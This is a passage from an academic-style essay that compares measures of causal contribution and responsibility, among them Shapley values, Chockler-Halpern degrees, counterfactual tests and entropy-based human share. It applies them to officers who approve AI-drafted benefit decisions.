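In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and three colleagues (2025) make a related case against degrees of causal contribution, using their own collaboration as the example. They imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks that anybody could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. These facts matter for different purposes. The others may owe the first author the most gratitude and still think it is that author's turn to do the rewriting. Asking who contributed more is therefore unhelpful unless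 one specifies the kind of contribution.

In general, they recommend skipping degrees of causation and arguing directly from the facts behind them. Suppose somebody claims that one polluter is more to blame than another because it was more of a cause, and that it was more of a cause because its action made the damage more probable. We could appeal to the probability itself. Often we don't need even that, because the first polluter caused more of the pollution. In the office, an auditor could record who chose the amount, who read the file and who drafted the reasons, without converting these into percentages of causing.

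Baron and colleagues argue against combining the separate quantities into an overall ranking, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. In this argument, each way of contributing is a voter who ranks the contributors. The overall ranking should cope with any set of individual rankings, respect unanimity, compare two contributors without regard to a third, and never let one way of contributing dictate the result. Arrow showed that no method can meet all these conditions when there are at least three things to rank. However, the theorem applies only to rankings. If we can measure hours and ideas on a common scale, we can combine them in a weighted sum. Somebody then has to choose the weights, as with the editor and the selector earlier, and facts about causation don't determine what they should be.

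Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, reply that degrees don't have to be unique to be useful. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped could list dozens of causes, including yesterday's exercise, this morning's insulin and a small breakfast. To prevent another drop, they need to know which contributed most, and several imperfect measures can help. Illari and colleagues also reject the suggestion that people who give graded answers are only reporting their confidence. In experiments about businesses dumping waste, some participants were completely confident that a given business was a weak cause. When winning a prize requires both rolling a six and flipping heads, people rate the six as the greater cause, which is the order that Kaiserman's formula gives.

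This makes a good case for keeping degrees of causation as a tool for deciding where to intervene. An agency that wants fewer wrongful refusals should ask whether bad drafts or careless approvals contribute more to them. But whose decision a refusal was is a separate question. Illari and colleagues themselves agree with the skeptics that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

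### From causing to responsibility

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein formulates a principle called Proportionality, which says that, other things being equal, a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much they actually contributed to causing it. A similar principle for authorship would say that a decision is an officer's own in proportion to the officer's causal share. This would be the graded view, with causal share as the measure of contribution.

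Bernstein then presents the *Moral Difference Puzzle* with two cases. In both, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim at the same moment. In the first, either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. The puzzle is whether each assassin's responsibility differs between the cases. The assassins' intentions and actions are the same in both, which suggests that it doesn't. But if responsibility varies with causal contribution, and their contributions differ between the cases, then their responsibility must differ too.

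Which case is worse depends on how we think about causing. If causing means supplying what it takes to produce the effect, the first case is worse, because each assassin supplied all of it there and only half in the second. If causing means that the effect depends on the cause, the second case is worse, because either assassin could have saved the hardy victim by not firing. Bernstein supports the second view with an example in which five soldiers must all press a button to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one soldier's refusal is enough to save them. Bernstein doesn't choose between the two views, and concludes that our moral judgments draw on more than one causal relation, with no clear rule for which to use.

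The puzzle also involves luck, since neither assassin could know how hardy the victim was. If authorship depended on causal share, officers would be subject to the same kind of luck, because an officer's part in a decision could grow or shrink with facts about the drafting system that the officer could not know.

Defenders of Proportionality answer that we should measure contribution by closeness to sufficiency. Suppose ten units of a chemical will wipe out the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one. Both were necessary, so a measure based on necessity has to rank them equally, which seems wrong. Such a measure also dilutes each party's contribution when more parties act. If two companies each dump a lethal ten units and a third then does the same, the first two are further from being necessary, although they did no less. Chockler and Halpern's proposed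 measure, which counts how many changes it would take before the outcome depended on a given party, dilutes contributions in this way. Closeness to sufficiency avoids both results, and it implies that each assassin caused more in the first case.

These defenders attribute the opposite intuition to the *ability to prevent* the outcome. The hardy victim's killers could each have prevented the death and didn't, which is a further reason to blame them but doesn't mean they caused more. Separating blame from causation in this way seems right, and it fits the stamper, who can be at fault for refusals without being their author. The example of the nine units is a less convincing argument for degrees of causation, because Baron and colleagues can say that the first company simply supplied more of the chemical.

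One can also accept degrees of causation and reject Proportionality. Suppose ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber, and each of them is needed. One is a little stronger than the rest, but all of them try as hard as they can. The strongest may have contributed more to the rescue, yet it is odd to think that the strongest deserves more praise. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, holds that moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to a person, such as what they controlled and were aware of, so their causal contribution is irrelevant to it. If that is right, anyone who claims that causal share determines authorship will have to argue for it without appealing to responsibility.

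### Whether authorship is a pie

People often assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, so that whatever one party takes, the others lose. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman warned against this mistake in 1985, and Kaiserman later named it the *pie fallacy*. Suppose an assassin's bullet kills the victim, and then suppose there is also a second assassin whose bullet would have been enough. The first assassin has still done the same thing with the same result. If the amount of responsibility were fixed, the second assassin's involvement would halve the first's share, and murderers could reduce their guilt by recruiting accomplices.

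A person's part can still be smaller when others are involved. On Kaiserman's view, each of the hardy victim's killers is less responsible than a lone assassin would be, because each bullet did only part of the causing. But an assassin's part would have been just as small if the other bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off by accident. A person's degree of responsibility depends on their own relation to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. Braham and van Hees leave room for this too. They design their causal shares to add up to 1, but allow that a person with a partial share might bear full responsibility.

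Does the same hold for authorship? Suppose the agency's system used to draft only an outcome and an amount, and after an upgrade it drafts conditions and reasons as well. The checker still studies each file and reaches a view on all four before opening the draft. The system's part has grown, but the checker seems to have lost nothing. The checker and the system resemble the two assassins whose bullets were each enough, since each arrived at the whole decision. If the editor used to write the reasons and now leaves them to the system, the editor's part has shrunk because the editor does less. It would have shrunk just as much if the reasons had come from a printed form.

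A percentage breakdown like ArtSplit's suits the authorship of a text, but not the authorship of a decision. Kaiserman remarks that an effect can have two complete causes, but that it is plausibly part of the meaning of "author" that nobody can author a book twice over. This fits text, because a sentence that the system wrote is one that the officer didn't write. But two people can reach the same decision separately, as two doctors do when each examines a patient and recommends the same operation. The decision in the letter to the tenant can be fully the checker's even if the system wrote every word.

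So a larger AI part need not mean a smaller human part. The human part does shrink where the two compete to settle the same thing, such as the amount of a grant, and it will tend to shrink in practice if officers stop studying files once the drafts get good.

### Dividing the gain in accuracy

Sometimes, though, there is a fixed total to divide. If two parties do better together than either would alone, we can ask how much of the improvement to credit to each. The standard answer is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. To calculate it, we imagine the parties joining one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average each party's additions over every possible order.

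In an invented example, guessing gets 50% of decisions right, the officer alone gets 80%, the AI system alone gets 90%, and the two together get 94%, which is 44 points better than guessing. If the officer joins first, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points. If the officer joins after the system, accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, a gain of 4 points. The average gain is 17 points, so the officer gets 17 of the 44 points, or 39%. The system adds 40 points if it joins first and 14 if it joins second, so it gets the average of 27 points, which is the rest of the 44.

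The officer accounts for 68% of the gain when counted first and 9% when counted last, a range that the average does not show. An agency that has always had officers and has just bought the system will naturally count the officer first. One that already has the system and wonders whether to keep paying officers will count the officer last. The Shapley value is fair in the sense that it favors neither order, but each agency is asking about one particular order.

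A contributor's causal share also depends on the baseline. Tossing a coin would get half the decisions right on average. If three quarters of the applicants qualify, granting every application would get 75% right. The baseline could also be zero, on the ground that an office with nobody in it decides nothing.

| Starting point | Officer counted first | Officer counted last | Average | Total gain | Officer's share |
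|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no decisions) | 80 | 4 | 42 | 94 | 45% |
| 50 (coin toss) | 30 | 4 | 17 | 44 | 39% |
| 75 (grant everything) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 19 | 24% |

The officer, the system and their joint results are the same in every row.

The Shapley value is designed to divide the total gain into shares, so one contributor's share can shrink because another contributor improves. If the system's solo accuracy rises from 90% to 93% while the officer's solo accuracy and the joint result stay the same, the officer's share falls from 39% to 35%. That may be a sensible way to divide a bonus, but it would be a strange way to decide how far a ruling was the officer's own.

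It also measures contribution to the quality of decisions, whereas authorship seems to depend more on their content. An officer who rewrites every letter and reconsiders every condition without making the decisions more accurate adds nothing when counted last. If the editor's changes are mistakes, their contribution when counted last is negative, even though the amounts in those letters are more clearly the editor's than anything else in them.

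### The stamper and the editor

We can now apply these measures to the stamper and the editor. Suppose the tenant receives the $900 over three months that the system drafted for her. This required the system to draft exactly that grant and the officer to let it through unchanged. We assume the system has a 0.4 probability of drafting that grant for a file like hers. The editor lets nine drafts in ten through, so the probability that the draft goes through unchanged is 0.9 with the editor. For the stamper we assume 0.99, to allow for an occasional misclick. We also treat the drafting and the officer's decision as independent.

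Braham and van Hees's measure gives each officer half of the decision, because both the draft and the approval were needed. This is hard to accept as a measure of authorship, since it makes the stamper an equal partner in every letter. Kaiserman's formula gives the editor only two percentage points more than the stamper for reading every draft and being prepared to change it. The editor's share is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, and the stamper's is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.99), or 29%.

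The stamper's share stays close to 29% as the chance of a slip shrinks toward zero, but falls to zero if the stamper never slips. The draft then makes the grant certain without any help, so the stamp is redundant and no longer counts as one of the causes. Misclicking once a year is a poor reason to give an officer more than a quarter of the decision, even though many people will like the idea that an officer who could never have refused has no part in it.

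The shares also depend on how often the system drafts a grant like the tenant's. If the probability is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the editor's share rises from 31% to 47%, even though the editor reviews her file no more carefully, because an approval is then closer to bringing about the grant by itself.

The stamper is an awkward case because a contribution can be close to necessary without being close to sufficient. Baron and colleagues use the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. The fire needed oxygen, but oxygen is always there and was nowhere near enough to start it, while the lightning came much closer. The stamp is like the oxygen, because every letter needs it but it doesn't determine what any letter says. Somebody who measures by necessity will therefore rate the stamper highly, while somebody who measures by sufficiency will give more weight to the draft.

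The editor's changes are easier to assess, as long as we specify the outcome. Suppose the editor cuts the tenant's grant from $900 to $700. The system contributed most to her getting a grant at all, but once there was a grant to alter, the editor's change was enough to make it $700. Across a hundred grants drafted at $900 each, ten such cuts reduce the $90,000 total by $2,000. By that measure the editor is responsible for about 2% of the money, but the percentage doesn't reflect how much the cuts matter to the ten people who each got $200 less.

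For the other nine tenths of the editor's work, these measures capture only that the editor let the amount stand, as the stamper did, and how likely that was. They leave out what is relevant, which is whether the editor let it stand because it was right and would have changed it if it had been wrong.

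## Counterfactual dependence: whether the decision would have been different

We can ask what would have happened if the officer's part had been different, instead of dividing the decision into shares. The simplest way to do this is the *but-for test*, which courts use to decide whether a defendant caused a harm. Under this test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well when the editor cuts the tenant's grant from $900 to $700. The tenant would have received $900 without the editor's change, so the editor caused the cut.

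The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any one of which could have killed him. If any one of the marksmen had not fired, he would still have died, so by this test none of them caused his death.

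One repair is to describe the outcome in more detail, since without the first bullet the barrister would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues reply that what matters is his death, regardless of small differences in how he died. The repair would also count far too many people as causes in the benefits office. Anyone who moved a comma in the letter would have caused the tenant to be refused, because without them she would not have received exactly that letter.

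### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, keep the idea of dependence but let it hold in circumstances that did not arise. A vote is a cause of the result if it would have been decisive had some of the other votes been different. (The full definition has further conditions, which stop irrelevant events such as a voter's sneeze from counting.) The fewer changes this takes, the higher the voter's degree of responsibility:

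degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this party. A party whose action was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5. If any one of the six supporters had voted the other way, the candidate would have lost. No other votes need to change, so k = 0 and each supporter scores 1. Now suppose the candidate wins 11–0. One supporter's switch would only have made it 10–1. If five others had already switched, the result would have been 6–5, and that supporter's vote would have been decisive. Four switches would not have been enough, because at 7–4 the candidate would still win after losing one more vote. So k = 5, and each supporter scores 1/6. After a 1001–0 win, each would score 1/501.

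The scores of the six supporters in the close vote add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a later statement of the theory, warns that the 2014 paper's degrees do not behave like probabilities. This helps in measuring authorship, since two people can each fully reach the same decision.

The scores depend on which alternatives we are willing to consider. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we allow the possibility that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still fails to hit the bottle, as it did in fact, the breakage depends on Suzy without any other change, and she scores 1. If we rule this out because Billy never misses, the breakage depends on Suzy only if we also imagine that Billy doesn't throw, and she scores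 1/2.

We also have to decide what counts as one change. Lagnado and colleagues describe a game in which a team wins only if every player's guess is within two of the right answer. One player is off by three and another by five. To make the first player decisive, we have to bring the second within the limit. That is one change if we count players and three if we count points, so the first player's responsibility for the loss is 1/2 or 1/4.

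### When both must agree and when either is enough

Suppose that the officer and the AI system each judge the tenant's application independently. The agency could award a grant only if both approve, or it could award one if either approves. The formula gives these scores:

| Rule for a grant | Officer | System | Result | Officer's score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | approves | approves | grant | 1 | 1 |
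| Both must approve | refuses | refuses | refusal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both must approve | refuses | approves | refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | approves | approves | grant | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough | refuses | refuses | refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | approves | refuses | grant | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an officer studies the file and concludes that the tenant should get her grant. The officer scores 1 under one rule and 1/2 under the other for the same work and conclusion. By changing one line of its procedures, the agency could halve the officer's score for every grant on which the system agreed. The scores describe the agency's rules well enough, but it is hard to believe they measure how far the decision is the officer's own.

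The comparison between the two rules can change when it takes into account what the officer knew beforehand. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected, given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the officer approves the tenant's application when there is a 60% chance that the system will approve it too. If both must approve, the officer's expected score for the grant is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If either is enough, it is (0.6 × 1/2) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.7. The officer's expected score is therefore higher when either approval is enough, although that rule gave the lower score once both had approved.

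Lagnado and colleagues tested whether people judge responsibility this way. They asked 40 people online to assess players in a game show, where each player had to click on a moving dot often enough in a limited time. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others had mixed rules. Before seeing any results, participants rated how critical a player was to the team. They then saw who had succeeded and rated the player's responsibility for the team's result from 0 to 100.

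In one set of challenges where the team always needed the player to succeed, the player's average rating was higher the closer the player was to being decisive. It was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make the player decisive, and 58 when only one would. In the two situations where the player was already decisive, it was 82 and 90.

But the formula left out a player's prior importance, which also mattered to participants. It gave a player who had failed the same score of 1/2 in two situations. Participants rated that player's responsibility at 66 if the team had needed the player and 25 if any of three players could have done the job. When all four members of a team failed, participants reversed the formula's order. They held a player more responsible if the team had needed all four to succeed (a formula score of 1/4) than if any one would have been enough (a score of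 1). Ratings correlated at 0.90 with a mixture of decisiveness and prior importance, compared with 0.77 for the formula alone.

In most of the benefits office, every letter needs the officer's signature. People would therefore probably rate the stamper as critical and hold them responsible for a wrongful refusal, though the stamper can be at fault for a refusal without being its author.

### Removing the signature or replacing the officer

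"Without the officer" could mean that nobody signs the letter or that something else takes the officer's place. Suppose the stamper or the checker approves the tenant's $900 grant. The difference they made depends on what we imagine instead:

| What we imagine instead | Probability that the grant goes out | Difference the officer made |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs | 0 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides whether to approve | 0.5 | 0.5 |
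| Software approves every draft | 1 | 0 |

Without the officer's signature there would be no decision, so by that comparison even an officer who stamps the draft without checking it gets full credit. If approval were automatic instead, the decision would be the same, so even an officer who checks the draft gets no credit. The two officers score the same in every comparison because they approved the same draft.

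Engineers face this choice of baseline when they assign credit to the steps in an AI agent's work. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) offers three baselines: a random action, the action of a fixed reference policy, and what the same agent typically does in that situation. For officers, the third would penalize consistency, which tenants have good reason to want. The stamper always approves, and the checker would always reach the same view of the same file, so neither makes a difference compared with their usual behavior. A selector who picks among the four drafts on a whim does get some credit, because the choice might have been different on another day.

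The law uses both kinds of comparison. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) point out in *If not me, then who?* that the but-for test concerns what would have happened without the defendant's action, while the "reasonable person" test for negligence puts somebody else in the defendant's position. A baseball statistic makes the second kind of comparison, between a player's value in wins and that of a likely replacement.

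Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments, each with 100 participants, to find out whether being easy to replace makes somebody less responsible. Half the participants read about villages where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor together built a ship. The other half saw machines made of three kinds of gear. Every ship or machine was a success, and every contributor was necessary to it, but the number of possible replacements varied. If replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, then

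replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With three replacements who are each available three times in four, replaceability is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. If each is available only one time in four, it is about 0.58.

In the first experiment, participants assigned less responsibility to people and gears that had more possible replacements, and the first replacement lowered responsibility the most. The second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson's average responsibility rating was 63 out of 100 when four replacements had time to help and 70 when all four were busy. The third experiment also varied how busy the actual contributor had been. Replaceability still lowered the ratings, while contributors who had been likely to help got, if anything, slightly more credit.

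These effects were modest, and a sizable minority ignored replacements altogether. In the first experiment, a model based on replaceability best fitted the ratings of 32 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople, while the other 18 came closer to giving equal credit for equal contributions. Even when extrapolated to somebody whose replacement was certain, the fitted model predicts a rating of about 60. People evidently think that a contributor who could easily have been replaced still contributed something.

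They have good reason not to. Wu and Gerstenberg discuss an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. A trader can think that someone else will make the deal anyway. A stamper could offer the same excuse, since the agency could switch on automatic approval tomorrow. But the excuse would work equally well for the checker, who did everything one could ask of an officer.

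### If the draft had been wrong

The two officers did the same thing with the draft they actually received. If the system had instead misread the tenant's file and drafted a refusal, the stamper would have sent it. The checker had already concluded that the tenant should get $900 over three months, and so would have noticed the disagreement and corrected the draft.

We can treat each officer as a function that takes a draft and returns a decision. The stamper returns the draft unchanged. The checker returns the same decision for every draft, as long as the file is the same. The editor corrects the amount but lets a wrong outcome through. The selector can avoid a bad draft only if one of the other three drafts is better. The rule-writer would never see the bad draft, but setting a different income limit would have changed every decision.

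With the checker, the system makes no difference to the decision. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a related comparison to assign responsibility for errors. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. An error is *avoidable* if human decision-makers working without the AI would not have made it, and *inevitable* if they would have. They hold the AI and whoever designed the flagging responsible for avoidable errors, and the human responsible for inevitable errors in flagged cases.

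Qi, Schölkopf and Jin make an exception for inevitable errors in cases that the AI did not flag. By their own comparison, flagging such a case would have changed nothing, but they still hold the AI and the designer responsible because a responsible system should have considered asking for help. This rule is sensible, but it rests on what the system should have done, not on whether doing it would have made a difference.

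An agency could measure how its officers respond to wrong drafts by mixing deliberate errors into the queue and catching any that officers miss before the letters go out. Suppose it plants 40 wrong drafts, half with a wrong amount and half with a wrong outcome. The checker might correct 36 of them (90%), the editor 18 (45%), all of them wrong amounts, and the stamper none. The ordinary record of corrections is much less informative because it also depends on how often the system is wrong. A referee who changes nothing in a hundred cases is almost certainly missing errors if the system gets one ruling in ten wrong, as Nevada's contract allowed, but even the most careful referee could have the same record if it gets only one in a thousand wrong.

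The result depends on which errors the agency plants. Almost anyone who glances at a letter will notice a grant of $90,000, but only someone who has read the file will notice that the draft ignores the tenant's sick pay. An average can also hide how an officer handled a particular case. An officer who studies 90 files carefully and stamps the last ten unread might catch 90% of planted errors, despite using no judgment on those ten. To find out whether the tenant's decision was the officer's own, we need to know whether the officer would have caught an error in the tenant's draft, given how they worked on it that day.

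### Whether an author has to make a difference

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person seems responsible for an act they could not have avoided. *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided* (Swenson, 2019) discusses a version in which a man named Black secretly puts a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of not voting for candidate A, Black will use the chip to make him do so. Jones votes for A on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible for his vote, although he would have voted for A either way.

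Suppose, similarly, that the benefits office's software has a hidden fault that restores the original draft whenever an officer tries to change it. The checker studies the tenant's file, agrees with the draft and approves it, so the fault never takes effect. The tenant would have received the same letter whatever the checker thought. But the fault doesn't seem to make the decision any less the checker's, or the stamper's approvals any more the stamper's. The difference between the two officers therefore lies in what they would have *tried* to do with a wrong draft, whether or not they would have succeeded.

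Swenson defends the opposite view about moral responsibility, the *Difference Making Requirement*, on which a person is responsible for something only if they could have acted so that it would not, or at least might not, have occurred. In a supporting case called Sharks, John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have killed him before he reached the child. John is to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the child's death.

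Swenson explains why Frankfurt's case seems to show otherwise by separating how much blame a person deserves from what they are to blame for. Luck can affect what people are responsible for without affecting how much blame they deserve. For example, two men might each shoot at a victim in the same circumstances with the same intention, but a passing bird stops one bullet while the other kills its target. The men deserve equal blame, although only one of them is to blame for a death.

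According to Swenson, Black's chip works like the bird. Jones deserves as much praise or blame as he would have without it, but he is responsible for fewer things. He is responsible for voting for A *on his own*, which he could have avoided, but not for voting for A. Swenson argues that people rightly sense that the chip doesn't excuse Jones, but wrongly conclude that he must be responsible for the vote itself.

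This requirement could be applied to authorship by separating the checker's decision that the tenant should get $900 from her actually getting it. The checker could have decided differently, but could not have changed what she received. On this reading, an author must be able to make a difference to what they decide, but not necessarily to what the office sends. This seems better than taking the requirement to mean that the hidden fault makes the decision no longer the checker's own. On Swenson's view, luck can affect which decisions are a person's own, but it is hard to see how code that never ran, and that nobody knew about, could change whose decision it was.

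### Decisions made over several steps

Many decisions take more than one exchange. The system might ask the tenant for a doctor's letter, the officer might agree to wait, and the system might then draft a new decision based on the reply. If an early step had been different, the officer and the system might both have acted differently later, so it is harder to tell whose actions account for the final result.

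*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by simulating treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital sooner. In one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation in round 10. The researchers estimated that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had instead given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

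Some of that improvement would have come from later choices. To measure how much, Triantafyllou and colleagues kept the original treatment at step 10 but made the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have acted following the override. Changing only these later actions gave a success rate of about 37%, which accounted for 45.6% of the total effect. The override's effect on the patient's condition accounted for the other 54.4%. They used the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician's later actions and the AI's, and the AI's share was larger.

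The division could affect how much blame the clinician deserves. A clinician should be able to foresee what a drug will do to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the patient's new condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate that a clinician who is excused for the AI's responses bears 73.5% of the blame. It follows that 26.5% of the effect ran through the AI's later recommendations and 19.1% through the clinician's own later choices.

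The researchers also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. In 600 failed runs, they found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. As trust increased, less of these actions' effect came through the clinician's later choices, and at complete trust none of it did. A clinician with complete trust is a stamper, and zero is a more plausible score for a stamper than the 29% or 50% that measures of causal share gave. A checker could still get some credit, because the altered course of treatment might include recommendations that the checker would have overridden.

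This method requires a model of how both parties would behave in situations that never arose, and different models can fit the same records but predict different behavior in those situations. Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by making assumptions about the unobserved influences on each choice, and acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which introduced the underlying method, repeated its sepsis analysis with five randomly chosen versions of one such assumption and reached similar conclusions each time. This is reassuring about the simulation, but it doesn't establish that real clinicians behave like the simulated one.

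With AI agents, researchers can sometimes test what would have happened instead of modeling it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that delete or replace one step in an agent's work, rerun the rest and compare the results. One of these methods, C3, holds fixed everything several agents have done up to a certain point, tries different messages from one of them and measures what follows. An agency could test its drafting system this way, but it can't make an officer forget the tenant's file and start again. It would have to estimate the officer's response from how they handle similar cases, including some with planted errors.

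Another approach is to trace who influenced what, without asking what would have happened otherwise. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) applied a tool called CoTrace to 638 logs of people working with AI models. CoTrace breaks each goal into specific requirements and uses a language model to judge which earlier messages led to each one. By this measure, the AI models contributed 11–26% to shaping goals and 96–99% to carrying them out. They contributed more to detailed requirements than to the overall direction.

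A trace and a but-for test can give different results. Suppose the system proposes that the landlord must confirm the tenant's arrears, and the checker would have added the same condition a minute later. The system gets credit for the condition under a trace but not under the but-for test, because the letter would have included it anyway. The trace is easier to produce because it needs only a record of what happened, but that record would look the same if the officer had accepted the condition without thinking about it.

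## Information measures of the unique human contribution

An agency can estimate the unique human contribution from its records of what the system drafted and what the officer sent, even though it can't rerun the cases. This contribution is the share of the variation in decisions that the drafts don't explain. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) expresses this idea as a formula. It uses "responsibility" to mean a person's causal contribution to outcomes, not duty, liability or blame.

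### Entropy and the human share

The formula uses *entropy*, which measures how uncertain we are about something before we learn it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If 90% of an office's decisions are grants, we can guess most of them in advance, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If every decision is a grant, it is zero. For a decision Z whose possible values z occur with probabilities p(z),

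H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

*Conditional entropy*, written H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once we know Y. If Y stands for everything the machine produced, then

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Suppose the system recommends grants and refusals equally often, and the officer overrides each equally often. Half the final decisions are then grants, so H(Z) is one bit and the human share equals the uncertainty that remains.

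| How often the officer follows the recommendation | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| Half the time (tossing a coin) | 1 |

The score rises steeply at first. An officer who departs from only 11% of recommendations already has a share of one half.

When the machine produces a single recommendation, we can calculate the numerator as H(Z, Y) − H(Y), which is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the decision together, minus the uncertainty about the recommendation. Suppose nine recommendations in ten are grants, and the officer still departs from one in ten of either kind. H(Z, Y) is then 0.94, H(Y) is 0.47 and H(Z) is 0.68, so the human share is 0.47 ÷ 0.68, or 0.69. The officer scored 0.47 for the same rate of departures when the recommendations were evenly balanced. (In a later paper on their experiments, Douer and Meyer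 (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, print the numerator with the entropy of the person's action subtracted instead of the machine's. That looks like a slip, since the correct definition stands beside it. Here it would give 0.38 instead of 0.69.)

The score also depends on how finely we describe a decision. If we record only "grant" or "refuse", the editor's share is 0, because the editor never changes that outcome. Among the grants, we can also measure the editor's share of the variation in amounts. If the drafts contain eight equally common amounts, and the editor changes the amount in one grant in ten and is equally likely to choose any of the other seven, that share is 0.25.

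### What the model predicts

The full model divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine may contribute to any stage, and Y includes all of its contributions. Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and a person then decides whether to engage. They assumed that the person and the weapon receive different evidence, that either can be wrong, and that the person combines both sources rationally.

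Under these assumptions, the human share depends mainly on whether the person or the system is better at telling targets from other objects. The usual measure of this ability is *detection sensitivity*, the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, in units of the readings' spread. The human share is below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and close to zero when it is more than three times the person's. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good. It is higher, at 60–80%, when both are poor, because a rational person gives poor advice little weight.

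A large difference in priorities between the person and the system's designers can raise the human share again. For example, a system may be three times as sensitive as the person, but its designers may have cared far less than the person does about hitting civilians. The person should then rely on it less, and the human share can rise from under 10% to 40–50%.

In this model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for the person's approval or proceeds unless the person stops it, provided there is enough time to act, because the same information reaches the same person either way. But real people seem to respond to how an organization describes their role. In an experiment with 400 participants, Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people contributed less to the outcome when they supervised automation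 that made decisions than when it advised them. A benefits agency might therefore reduce its officers' contribution by retitling them "supervisors", even if it didn't change the software.

### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which students played quality inspectors at a factory. On each trial, a participant saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which were longer on average. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

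The first experiment had 60 participants in four groups of 15. For half of the participants, the two batches overlapped heavily, which made these participants weak judges. For the other half, the batches were easier to tell apart. Everyone used both a less accurate system, which was correct on 69% of items, and a more accurate one, which was correct on 87%. The order of the systems also varied between groups, but it had no significant effect on the participants' measured share. In the second experiment, 30 weak judges used two systems with the same high sensitivity. One matched the participants' priorities, while the other was biased so heavily toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

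The predicted share is what a rational participant would have contributed, and the measured share comes from what participants did. Participants reported their felt contribution by answering three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they had relied on the system.

| Experiment | Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
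| 1 | Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
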